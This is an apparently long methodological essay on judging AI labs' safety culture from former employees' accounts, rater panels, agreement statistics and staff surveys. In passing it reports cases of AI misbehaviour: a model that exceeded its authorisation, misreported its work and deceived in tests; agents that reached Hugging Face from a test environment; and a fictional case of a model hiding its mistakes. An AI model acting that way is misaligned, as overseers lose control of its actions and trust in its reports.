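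OpenAI had also recently held back a model. On 28 September, five days before the essay appeared, it confirmed that it had dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the decision came after the model failed OpenAI's own safety tests. In *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), Geo News quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had also been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests.

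This event deserves a good score, perhaps a 4, because the company let safety tests decide a launch. It is one confirmed instance of the habit Pusateri described. It doesn't refute Robinson, because a company can rush through 12 launches and stop before the next. It is also hard to judge how much the company sacrificed commercially. Safety culture matters most when caution and profit conflict, and here they may not have, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did.

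The cancellation also concerns a later stage than the failure Robinson cited, in which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during testing, before any decision about a launch. Jain said OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but used the phrase "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users.

Coders should record the company's evidence alongside Robinson's scores without averaging the two. An index based on company disclosures may already include the cancelled launch, and if former employees' scores also include it, those scores are no longer an independent check on the index.

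### Accounts too vague to score

Many public accounts give coders less to work with than Robinson's essay. When current and former employees published the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) complained that the letter said little about what safe development would look like in practice. Platformer found only one specific complaint from Daniel Kokotajlo in the accompanying New York Times article. It was that, in the view of some employees, Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this at the time.

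A coder would mark that complaint as heard, since Kokotajlo was passing on what other people believed about another company's release. Later evidence would have to show whether it was true. Kokotajlo also said that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first, a claim not tied to any date, team or decision.

Platformer predicted that readers' reactions to the letter would depend on what they already thought of the AI safety movement. Coders' existing views can affect their ratings in the same way. A coder who fears AI might enter a 1 for the phrase "recklessly racing", while a coder who doesn't might leave a blank. Two coders who fear AI would both enter a 1 and seem to confirm each other's rating, so a research team should pair coders who disagree about AI risk.

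Platformer acknowledged that contracts might explain why the charges seemed thin. Someone who saw a great deal may still give a vague account, so the right entry is a blank rating and a note of the subject for a panel to ask about.

Sometimes the same post contains a vague claim and a usable one. Jan Leike's statement that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" covers several years and a whole company. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) also quoted his statement that over the past few months his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A coder could score this second claim for the resources OpenAI gave to safety, because it covers a specific period and team and comes from a first-hand witness.

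When the two coders have finished, the researcher needs to know how far they agreed. Suppose (with invented numbers) that they sort 40 claims by whether each bears on safety culture. Both answer yes for 20 and no for 12, so they agree on 32, or 80 per cent. But each answered yes 60 per cent of the time, and two people doing that at random would agree on 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders achieved:

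kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

Agreement between the coders is respectable but not high. They should review the eight claims they disagreed on, rewrite any unclear rules, and test the revised rules on new accounts.

### One witness counted many times

*Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quoted Leike's best-known sentence on the day he posted it. Axios quoted it three days later, and *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) quoted it the following year. A researcher who codes all three articles still has only one person's account.

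Nolan was covering *The OpenAI Files*, which two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, released in June 2025. It compiles evidence from more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). But those sources include media reports, social media posts, legal complaints and open letters, and several may rely on the same witness. Nolan also noted that much of the information was already public. Anyone who codes both the compilation and the original articles will count some people more than once.

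Accounts from different witnesses can also reach the public through one reporter. Nolan's article mentions doubts about Sam Altman from four senior OpenAI figures: Mira Murati, Ilya Sutskever, and Dario and Daniela Amodei. All four come from the journalist Karen Hao's work, two from a magazine article and two from a book. Hao may have reported all four accurately, but they aren't independent checks on each other.

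*The OpenAI Files* (2025) describes itself as a collection of "documented concerns", so its length can't show how common those concerns were among staff. It groups them under restructuring, the chief executive's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. Coders should leave a board member's conflict of interest out of a safety-culture score unless it affected how the lab handled risk, even though it may matter a great deal to regulators. The compilation is most useful for finding the original accounts.

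An invented example shows how far double counting can move a score. Five leavers' accounts receive scores of 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, an average of 2.6. The harshest account appears in six articles and each of the others in one. A researcher who scores all ten articles gets

(6 × 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 4) / 10 = 1.8

The result also looks more certain than it should, because there seem to be ten witnesses.

The remedy is to keep one record per person and trace every quotation to its first appearance. In October 2026, Robinson's record would have included the essay, the NPR interview and an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times. He had hired a PR firm, which may have helped his account spread, although he wrote that the decision to speak out was his alone. Software that searches for repeated wording would catch some of the copies but probably miss translations, such as the Ukrainian report by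 Сизов (2026), *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*. Coders should add a claim from an interview to the record only if it is new.

### Choosing a panel

Even careful coding covers only the people who published something, and only the subjects they chose. In a panel, every rater gets the same questions.

Organisational researchers have long used key informants, people they ask to describe an organisation rather than themselves. Seidler's *On Using Informants* (1974) sets out a way to collect numerical data from informants while controlling for errors in their reports. *Conducting Interorganizational Research Using Key Informants* (Kumar, Stern and Anderson, 1993) deals with how to find several informants who are competent to answer and what to do when they disagree.

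Former employees are competent to rate an AI lab if they worked there long enough, in a relevant job, and recently. A panel might require a year's service, some direct contact with launches, testing, security or the handling of safety concerns, and a departure within the past two years, though the exact limits are a matter of judgement. Robinson would have met all these requirements in late 2026. By then, Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, would have been away too long to rate OpenAI's current culture but could have rated its culture in 2023. A one-year minimum also excludes anyone so alarmed that they quit after four months. Researchers could still interview them about events without asking for a rating.

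The raters should come from a list of everyone who left, with places reserved for different teams and kinds of exit. If 15 of 20 raters worked in safety, the average would mostly be the safety team's opinion of everybody else. The panel also needs both people who saw many launches and people who know a few in detail. Someone who documented launches, as Robinson did, will know how a dozen of them went, while an engineer who built test environments may know only two but could explain exactly what went wrong.

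Raters should score privately, before they discuss the questions with anyone. Former colleagues often stay in touch, and a famous scientist's view can become the group's view. Some key-informant studies ask people who disagree to talk until they settle on one answer. That can correct a misunderstanding, but it can also lead raters who were right to give in to the majority. If a panel discusses the questions, researchers should keep the first scores and treat any later changes as separate data. They should also ask raters which public accounts and safety indexes they have read.

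### Tying each score to behaviour

A question such as "How good was the safety culture, from 1 to 5?" leaves every rater to decide what a 3 means. A better one attaches each number to something a person could have observed. For example, a panel might ask what usually happened when a required safety test was unfinished on the planned launch date:

| Score | What usually happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The launch went ahead and nobody had to give a reason |
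| 2 | The launch went ahead after a manager gave a reason informally |
| 3 | The launch went ahead after a manager gave written reasons and set a date for finishing the test |
| 4 | The launch waited, unless a senior safety official approved an exception in writing |
| 5 | The launch waited until the test was finished |

This wording helps people with different temperaments use the scale in the same way, but it doesn't guarantee a true answer. The Dutch helicopter squadron's survey also used short descriptions of behaviour, and its results were more favourable than the accident investigators' findings.

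The question should give a fixed period, such as January to June 2026. "Your last year at the lab" would mean 2024 for one rater and 2026 for another, so the average of their ratings would not describe any single year. People who were there for only part of the period can still answer, but researchers should record how much of it they saw.

Every question also needs a "did not see" option, separate from the "cannot answer" option for people under contract. Without it, a recruiter who never attended a launch meeting may guess from the lab's reputation, and the guess will look like a score based on experience. Suppose eight of 20 raters saw what happened and average 2.5, while the other 12 guess 3.5 because the lab has a good name. The published average would be 3.1. Researchers should publish 2.5 and report that it comes from eight people.

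### Correcting for harsh raters

Some raters are harsher than others. A researcher can estimate this difference, called rater severity, by asking everyone to score the same short fictional cases. One case might read: "Two days before a launch, a tester reports that the model sometimes hides its mistakes. The manager delays the launch by a week, but the team completes only half of the extra tests before release." Since all the raters read the same words, differences in their scores can't come from having worked at different labs.

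The correction compares each rater's average on the cases with everyone's average:

corrected score = score for the lab − (rater's average on the cases − everyone's average on the cases)

Suppose everyone's average is 3.0. Rater P averages 2.4 on the cases and gives the lab 2.0. Rater Q averages 3.5 and gives the same lab 3.4. P's corrected score is 2.6 and Q's is 2.9, so a gap of 1.4 points shrinks to 0.3. (These numbers are invented too.)

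The estimate of a rater's severity has its own error. If a rater's score on a single case typically differs by 0.9 from their usual severity, the average of three cases will typically be off by about 0.5, almost as much as the correction for P. With six cases, the error falls to about 0.4. To limit the effect of this error, researchers can apply only part of the correction or use more cases, though busy raters won't read 20.

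Fictional cases can identify raters who are harsh in general, but not those with a grudge against their own lab. Someone who rates an invented lab fairly may still give their own a 1 because of how it fired them. The cases also can't reveal harshness that the whole panel shares, because the benchmark is the panel's own average. One way to check for this would be to give the same cases to safety staff from aviation or nuclear power. Robinson wrote that AI companies don't know how to operate that carefully but "other people do", and it would be useful to learn whether those people rate more kindly or more harshly than former lab employees.

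### Measuring agreement

Two labs can have the same average even if raters disagree much more about one of them. If Lab A's five raters give it 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, and Lab B's give it 1, 1, 3, 4 and 4, both labs average 2.6.

A common statistic, written r_wg, compares the variance of the actual ratings (their average squared distance from the mean, with a small adjustment for sample size) with the variance expected if people picked numbers at random. On a five-point scale, random picking gives a variance of 2. Lab A's ratings have a variance of 0.3 and Lab B's have 2.3:

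Lab A: r_wg = 1 − 0.3 / 2 = 0.85

Lab B: r_wg = 1 − 2.3 / 2 = −0.15

Researchers usually report a negative result as zero, meaning no agreement.

To be useful, ratings must differ between labs as well as agree within each one. If every rater gave every lab a 3, agreement would be perfect but nobody could tell the labs apart. Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from consistent differences between labs. Suppose those differences have a variance of 0.3 and the raters' individual errors have a variance of 0.7. The reliability of one rater, which statisticians call an intraclass correlation, is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7), or 0.3. With only nine or so labs, any estimate of the actual reliability would be rough.

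A reliability of 0.3 is poor for a single rater, but averaging several raters cancels out much of their individual error. With five raters, the error variance falls from 0.7 to 0.14, and the reliability becomes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.14), or 0.68. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answer for any number of raters, *k*, from the reliability of one, *r*:

reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

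five raters: (5 × 0.3) / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 0.68

ten raters: (10 × 0.3) / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 0.81

Twenty raters would give 0.90, so the second ten add much less than the first. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Ten friends who have spent a year discussing the same resignation essay will tend to share errors, which makes their combined rating less reliable than the formula predicts.

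### More raters, same bias

Shared bias doesn't shrink as a panel grows. Suppose a lab's true level is 3.0 and every leaver's view of it is 0.8 points too low. With the error variance above, an average from five raters would be near 2.2, give or take about 0.4. With 50 raters, it would still be near 2.2, but give or take only about 0.1, so people would be more confident in the wrong answer.

Worse, shared bias can raise the reliability figure. If one lab treats leavers kindly and another treats them badly, their raters' scores will differ consistently, and the calculation will include that difference in the variance between labs. Suppose only 0.2 of the 0.3 variance between labs comes from safety culture, and the other 0.1 from how the labs handle exits. Ten raters would still give a reliability of 0.81, but culture would account for only 0.2 / (0.3 + 0.07), or 54 per cent, of the variance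 in the labs' averages.

No statistic computed from leavers' ratings alone can separate those two parts. Recruiting leavers with opposing interests may help if their biases partly cancel out. Asking about specific behaviour that someone else can check also helps.

### When teams really differ

Reliability calculations treat disagreement within a lab as error, but the raters may have worked in different parts of it. Suppose six former researchers give a lab an average of 2.0 and six former product staff give it 4.0. The overall average of 3.0 describes neither group's experience. It also depends on the mix of raters. With nine researchers and three product staff, it would be 2.5, and with three researchers and nine product staff, it would be 3.5.

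If the researchers also score the fictional cases two points lower, they are probably just harsher raters. If the two groups score the cases alike, the gap more likely comes from what they saw at the lab, although a grievance common to one team could also produce it. Those running the study should then publish each team's average separately, as long as each team has enough raters (say, five) that no individual can be identified. For catastrophic risk, the lowest average may matter most, because one careless team is enough to let a dangerous model out.

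Such a split could easily have occurred at OpenAI in autumn 2026. Someone who had worked on the test environment from which agents reached Hugging Face and someone who had worked on the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra might honestly have given the company a 2 and a 4, respectively.

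## Checking accounts against what came out later

Former employees can agree about a lab and all be wrong, and no agreement statistic would show it. A better test is to compare their specific claims about what happened with the documents, admissions and testimony that came out afterwards.

Forecasts don't belong in that test. Kokotajlo told the New York Times in 2024 that there was a 70 per cent chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. The outcome will test Kokotajlo's foresight, but not the accuracy of Kokotajlo's description of OpenAI. For example, a disaster at another company would bear out the forecast without revealing anything about OpenAI's habits. Robinson's argument that trial and error guarantees failures is also a forecast.

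### Seven claims

The table sorts seven event claims by their current status. "Confirmed" means that documents show the event happened or that the company admitted it. Testimony, even under oath, doesn't count as confirmation. "Contradicted" would mean that documents show the event did not happen.

| Claim | Lab | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers who refused to sign the exit terms could lose vested equity | OpenAI | Kokotajlo and others, 2024 | Confirmed |
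| A major security incident took place | OpenAI | Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Confirmed, though OpenAI disputes his account of its security |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before a safety board had reviewed it | OpenAI and Microsoft | Kokotajlo, 2024; Rosie Campbell, 2026 | Partly confirmed |
| A safety team went short of promised computing power | OpenAI | Leike and anonymous insiders, 2024 | Unresolved |
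| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen the most advanced models | OpenAI | William Saunders, 2024 | Unresolved |
| Sam Altman misreported the legal department's view on a safety review | OpenAI | Mira Murati, 2026 | Unresolved |
| Managers fired an engineer for raising safety concerns | xAI | The engineer, 2026 | Unresolved |

Six of the seven concern OpenAI, so the table is no use for comparing labs.

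Aschenbrenner said in a June 2024 podcast interview that he had sent OpenAI's board a memo about weak security after a major incident. The following month, the New York Times reported that an intruder had entered the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI acknowledged the incident but rejected Aschenbrenner's description of its security, which remains in dispute. Saunders later testified to a Senate subcommittee that engineers could get around access controls. The break-in makes his testimony slightly more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because an outsider reading messages is a different failure from an insider copying a model.

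The table leaves out the Washington Post's well-known July 2024 report that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners. The people who described the rush were anonymous and may still have worked at OpenAI, so the report can't count for or against the reliability of former employees as raters.

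The xAI case is a lawsuit from June 2026, described in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that the engineer, who now heads an AI safety think tank, says he repeatedly warned about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in xAI's chatbot Grok. Emails could show that he gave the warnings, and a termination letter could show that xAI dismissed him. It is much harder to show that the warnings caused the dismissal, and only that would reveal much about the company's culture. If the two sides settle, outsiders may never learn why he was dismissed.

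### The promised computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and Sutskever, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly access to specialised chips. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to 20 per cent. They also said that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for "flex" compute, the extra capacity that researchers can ask for between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

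It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had defined it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of it in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little for ten months without breaking the promise, at least until it disbanded the team. The claim that OpenAI refused the team's requests is easier to check, because a log of requests and answers would settle it.

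Six sources is a lot for a team of about 25, though Kahn didn't say that all six belonged to it. They feared losing their jobs or their equity, so some of them probably still worked at OpenAI. Five supported Leike's complaint and said the shortage got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. The sixth said it had existed from the beginning. That disagreement makes it less likely that the sources rehearsed their story, but it doesn't settle what caused the shortage. The team may have suffered because Sutskever, its strongest advocate, had lost his influence, if the shortage followed the boardroom fight, but if it came first, the promise may never have meant much.

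This claim bears more directly on safety culture than any other in the table, because product teams can't use the chips that a safety team is using. But every research group wants more chips. Suppose (with invented numbers) that OpenAI refused 80 per cent of Superalignment's flex requests. That would show that chips were scarce if OpenAI also refused 80 per cent of other teams' requests, but that it gave Superalignment lower priority if it refused only 30 per cent of theirs.

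### The Bing test in India

Kokotajlo's complaint about Bing was second-hand, and Microsoft denied it at the time. His former colleague Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, has since made a similar claim under oath. According to NeuronFeed, she testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. The board is a joint Microsoft and OpenAI body that reviews advanced models before release.

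There is good independent evidence that an early chatbot was running in India. Fortune (2023) described a user there whom the chatbot called "either delusional or paranoid", months before similar exchanges made news in the United States. According to Futurism, a Microsoft spokesperson also seemed to confirm early testing. Neither report establishes which model the chatbot used or whether the board had seen it.

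Microsoft has said that the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and applied them to several models, including GPT-4. That is compatible with Campbell's testimony, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 before its main launch but missed an earlier trial.

Microsoft ran the test, so a missed review would reflect first on Microsoft's habits. For OpenAI, the question is whether it made Microsoft follow the rules they had agreed on. OpenAI's directors seem to have cared about this, since the deployment was one of the red flags that led them to fire Altman in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

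OpenAI's lawyers also got Campbell to say that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Her answer is weak evidence for a panel ranking labs because she knew OpenAI from the inside but, even under oath, was guessing about xAI.

### Sworn testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Campbell was a witness in the 2024 lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI and Altman of betraying the organisation's non-profit mission. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs xAI's parent company. Several former insiders testified under penalty of perjury at the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

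The verdict does not help in judging what they said. Fortune (2026) reported that jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits.

Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, made the most specific claim about safety. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had told her the legal department had exempted a new model from the safety board. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion was at issue, and concluded that Altman's statement was false. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports that she answered no when asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth.

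*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Altman told the court he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest. A message Kwon wrote at the time would be better evidence than either statement, but it might not prove a lie, since Altman could have misunderstood what Kwon told him.

Murati's interests could bias her account for or against Altman. She now runs her own AI company, but in 2023 she wanted him to stay as chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She also testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and told different people opposite things. These complaints are about how he managed executives, so a coder should score the episode with the safety board and leave these complaints out.

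Departed executives also helped create the culture they describe. Kahn's sources named Murati among the people involved in refusing compute to Superalignment. She did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, and the refusals may have been reasonable. But an executive's account of what went wrong at the top is worth checking against the decisions that executive was making at the time.

Sutskever's 2023 memo adds little independent support for Murati's claim. The 52-page memo, which he sent to the board's independent directors, accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and included a section on the safety-board episode. In October 2025 testimony, reproduced in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said that all the screenshots in that section had come from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon, and he didn't know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety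 board. Asked whether he knew if Altman had supported or opposed that review, he answered, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it."

On this episode, then, Murati and Sutskever count as one source. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, may not be fully independent of them either, since she testified that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for the decision. But Toner and her colleagues also had their own dealings with Altman, and Sutskever had first-hand knowledge of other matters, such as Altman telling him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. Researchers have to check independence claim by claim, because the same witness may have seen one event and only heard about another.

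Witnesses' interest in the outcome also varied widely. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that it wasn't told before ChatGPT was released. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Lawyers also chose much of what the jury heard for its effect. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described how Musk's side used former insiders' testimony to attack Altman's credibility.

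### Why seven famous claims are not a success rate

At least two of the seven claims are true, and possibly all of them. None falls in the "contradicted" category, but this doesn't show that former employees are rarely mistaken. These claims became famous because reporters or lawyers thought them worth pursuing, and claims that fail a reporter's first checks don't get that attention.

False claims are also harder to settle in public than true ones, because a lab would usually have to release confidential records to disprove them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that former employees make 100 claims about events, of which 60 are true. Documents eventually confirm 12 of the true claims, and the labs publicly disprove two of the 40 false ones. Of the 14 settled claims, 12 (86 per cent) are true, compared with 60 per cent of all the claims.

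A fairer test would start with claims nobody has checked. Researchers could ask a panel of former employees to describe specific events, pick some at random, and write down in advance what evidence would confirm or contradict each one. They would then ask each lab for the relevant records and publish every result, including how often each lab refused.

### When a second report helps

Most claims will stay unsettled, so a researcher needs a way to weigh reports that fall short of proof. Take the claim that a lab skipped a required safety test. Suppose that, before anyone speaks, the researcher puts the probability at 10 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 9. A former employee then reports that it happened. Suppose such a report is 15 times likelier if the lab skipped the test than if it didn't, say 30 per cent against 2 per cent. (These numbers are invented as well.) Multiplying the odds by 15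 gives:

after one report: odds 15 to 9, probability 15 / 24 = 63 per cent

after a second, independent report: odds 225 to 9, probability 225 / 234 = 96 per cent

If the second person is only repeating what the first one told them, their report is just as likely whether or not the event happened, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 63 per cent. Sutskever's section on the safety board repeats what Murati told him, so it adds no evidence to her account.

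Many cases fall in between. Two engineers may have sat in the same meeting and later talked it over, so that the second report is only twice as likely if the event happened as if it didn't. The probability then rises to 77 per cent. The figure of 15 also assumes that the witness was there. For someone who heard the story secondhand, even 3 might be too high, and at 3 a single report would raise the probability from 10 to only 25 per cent.

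The same calculation can include a company's denial. If labs deny true allegations 60 per cent of the time and false ones 90 per cent of the time, a denial multiplies the odds that an allegation is true by two-thirds. After one first-hand report, it would lower the probability from 63 to 53 per cent. The denial is weak evidence because labs would often deny true allegations too.

None of this gives the probability that the lab has a poor safety culture. A big lab runs many tests, and even a careful one may occasionally skip one. If, for example, 90 per cent of labs with a poor culture and 50 per cent of labs with a good one skipped at least one test a year, learning for certain that a lab had skipped a test would raise the probability of a poor culture from 50 to 64 per cent.

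### What employee reviews have predicted

Other industries have enough companies for researchers to compare insiders' opinions with outcomes on a large scale. Green and colleagues found that changes in current employees' Glassdoor ratings predicted share returns, but changes in former employees' ratings did not reliably do so. The effect was stronger among reviewers in the company's headquarters state, which fits the idea that people closer to the decisions know more. It came mainly from ratings of career opportunities and senior management. Rating changes also helped predict earnings surprises in the next quarter.

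Profit is a poor measure of safety, and for a lab in a race, higher profit may even indicate less safety. Cutting a month of tests could bring a launch forward and improve the next quarter's results.

Misconduct is a more relevant outcome. In *Tone at the Bottom* (2022), Dennis Campbell and Ruidi Shang used the text of Glassdoor reviews to estimate each company's risk of misconduct, then tested the estimates on data they had not used to build the model. The text improved predictions of later violations even after accounting for star ratings, company size, performance, industry, past violations and press coverage. It was also associated with later whistleblower complaints. Because the text contained information that the star ratings left out, a panel has good reason to ask for explanations as well as scores.

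The study covers reviews in general, so it doesn't show that what former employees write is better evidence than what current employees write. Recorded violations also depend on how closely regulators look and whether a law applies, and much of what worries people about AI labs is legal. Nine labs are also too few to train a model like the one in the study.

### Boeing's factory warnings

In one aviation case, investigators later examined much of what insiders had warned about. Ed Pierson was a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington. In June 2018 he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that tired employees under schedule pressure were bypassing established procedures, and recommended stopping the production line until workers caught up. Boeing kept it running, and Pierson retired that August. A 737 MAX crashed in October and another the following March, killing 346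 people in total.

Pierson had warned about manufacturing, but investigators traced the crashes largely to a design problem, so the crashes do not clearly prove him right. Flight-control software called MCAS could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. A House of Representatives committee's 2020 report did list production pressure among the underlying causes, although much of what it meant by this was competition with Airbus. Ethiopian investigators blamed production defects for the sensor failure in the second crash, but the US National Transportation Safety Board thought a bird strike was more likely.

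A closer match came in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that held the panel in place. The safety board faulted Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of factory workers. The finding sounds very like Pierson's complaint, but it concerned work done in 2023, so it can't show what the factory was like in 2018.

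A narrower warning is easier to check, and can sometimes be confirmed without an accident. John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's South Carolina plant, complained that the plant had lost track of defective parts. A 2017 review by the Federal Aviation Administration found that at least 53 such parts were missing.

It makes more sense to score a warning on the conditions it described than on whether a disaster followed. Scoring by outcome would give Pierson full credit for the 2018 crash, mostly for the wrong reason, and no credit to someone who described the same conditions at a factory where, by luck, no disaster followed. The Boeing case also can't show how much likelier a disaster is when insiders are worried. People went looking for Boeing's internal warnings because aeroplanes had crashed, and nobody has collected the equivalent emails from manufacturers whose aeroplanes didn't.

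### When the measure and the check share sources

If an index of labs' safety culture draws on press reports of what former employees said, it will agree with former employees' ratings partly because both rely on the same accounts.

The overlap between an index's sources and former employees' accounts can be hard to see. Murati's testimony, for example, is now a court record, but an index that cites it is still citing a former employee.

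The simplest check is to re-score the index without any information from former employees, then compare it with their ratings again. In this invented example, the index is the average of two parts, and all scores run from 1 to 5.

| Lab | Leavers' panel rating | Part based on press reports of leavers | Part based on other evidence | Full index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| B | 2.5 | 2 | 4 | 3.0 |
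| C | 3.0 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| D | 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| E | 4.0 | 5 | 3 | 4.0 |

The full index has a correlation of 0.88 with the panel, which is significant at the 5 per cent level even with five labs. But the part of the index based on other evidence has a correlation of exactly zero, so all the apparent support came from former employees agreeing with each other.

A fall in the correlation could mean that the press reports contaminated the index, or that they were the only part of it that captured culture and the rest measured how well each lab writes its policies. To tell these apart, researchers need evidence about culture that does not depend on former employees, such as launch records or an auditor's interviews. They can also ask the panel about events that were not public when the index was compiled, and check whether the labs with low scores had more of them.

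## Weighing former employees against surveys of current staff

The most obvious alternative to asking former employees about a lab's culture is to survey its current staff. The lab, or an outside researcher with its permission, sends the same questionnaire on safety culture to all employees or a random sample of them. Many of the errors in these surveys probably raise the score, whereas most of the errors in former employees' ratings lower it.

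### Why staff surveys tend to flatter

Some people won't reply. The error this causes has a simple formula:

error in the average = share who did not reply × (average of those who replied − average of those who did not)

Suppose 600 of a lab's 1,000 staff reply to a survey and their ratings average 3.9 out of 5, while the other 400 would have averaged 3.2. (These numbers are invented, as are all the labs' scores in this section.) The true average is 3.62, so the survey overstates it by 0.28, or 0.4 × 0.7. Unhappy staff may ignore a survey because the last one changed nothing. Others are busy, and the busiest may be the people finishing a launch, whose answers would be the most useful.

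Current staff who reply may worry about being identified. Companies often break results down by team, seniority and length of service. In a lab of 1,000 with 20 teams, three levels of seniority and five bands of service, those categories sort people into 300 groups of about three each. Anyone with a staff list could then guess who wrote what. The usual remedy is to publish nothing about groups smaller than, say, ten, but that could hide the results of the small team that tests models for dangerous abilities.

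The fear has some basis. Alessia Vlasceanu, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, interviewed AI engineers and found that they knew and cared about the ethical risks of their work. They described organisations where "raising concerns costs you professionally". Interviews can't show how common that experience is, at frontier labs or elsewhere. But someone who has had it, or who watched OpenAI dismiss three safety staff in October 2026, will think carefully before giving a low score on a survey sent to their work email.

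Most lab employees also own shares in the company or expect to receive some if they stay. They may feel that a bad published score would hurt everyone they work with. Loyalty probably matters more than the shares, since a person who joined a lab because it seemed more careful than the others has a reason to keep believing that it is.

Managers can influence the results of a survey of current staff without changing any answers. They choose the questions and when the survey goes out, and they can tell a team that its score reflects on everyone. If the score counts towards a manager's bonus, that manager has a reason to coach staff on how to answer.

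Finally, a survey of current staff leaves out everyone who has gone, so the average can rise simply because worried people quit.

Surveys of current staff can also make a lab look worse than it is. A team that wants more people or computing power may rate the company lower to support its request, and people surveyed in the week after layoffs will give gloomier answers than usual.

### What a survey does better than a panel

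Researchers surveying current staff can use the lab's payroll to calculate the response rate, see which teams replied least, and follow up with a random sample of the people who didn't answer. This is much harder with former employees, because the lab may not share a list of them.

Surveys also collect far more answers. With 400 replies, a researcher can report separate results for research, security and product teams.

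Current staff also know what the lab is like now, and the lab can repeat a survey every few months to see whether a new policy made any difference.

The biggest advantage of surveying a random sample of current staff is that it can support claims about how common an experience is, such as keeping a safety concern to oneself in the past six months. A survey also reaches people who raised a concern, got a sensible answer and went back to work, and so have no reason to write publicly about it.

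### The staff surveys that exist

No frontier lab appears to have published a survey of its own staff about safety culture. Labs may well run such surveys privately, but outsiders can't see or use the results.

Anthropic does survey its staff about other things. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of Anthropic's employees with those of US adults. It found that 91 per cent of staff and 39 per cent of the public expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff and 5 per cent of US workers expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their own current work by then. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) gives the sample sizes as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults.

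The key findings are about AI's abilities, productivity and jobs, and don't cover whether the lab completes safety tests before launches. However, the survey shows that a lab can get answers from more than 1,300 of its people and publish them.

Staff who expect more dramatic progress from AI may give the same precautions a lower score, which would make labs harder to compare. Researchers should therefore ask respondents to safety-culture surveys what they expect from AI, and compare staff who have similar expectations.

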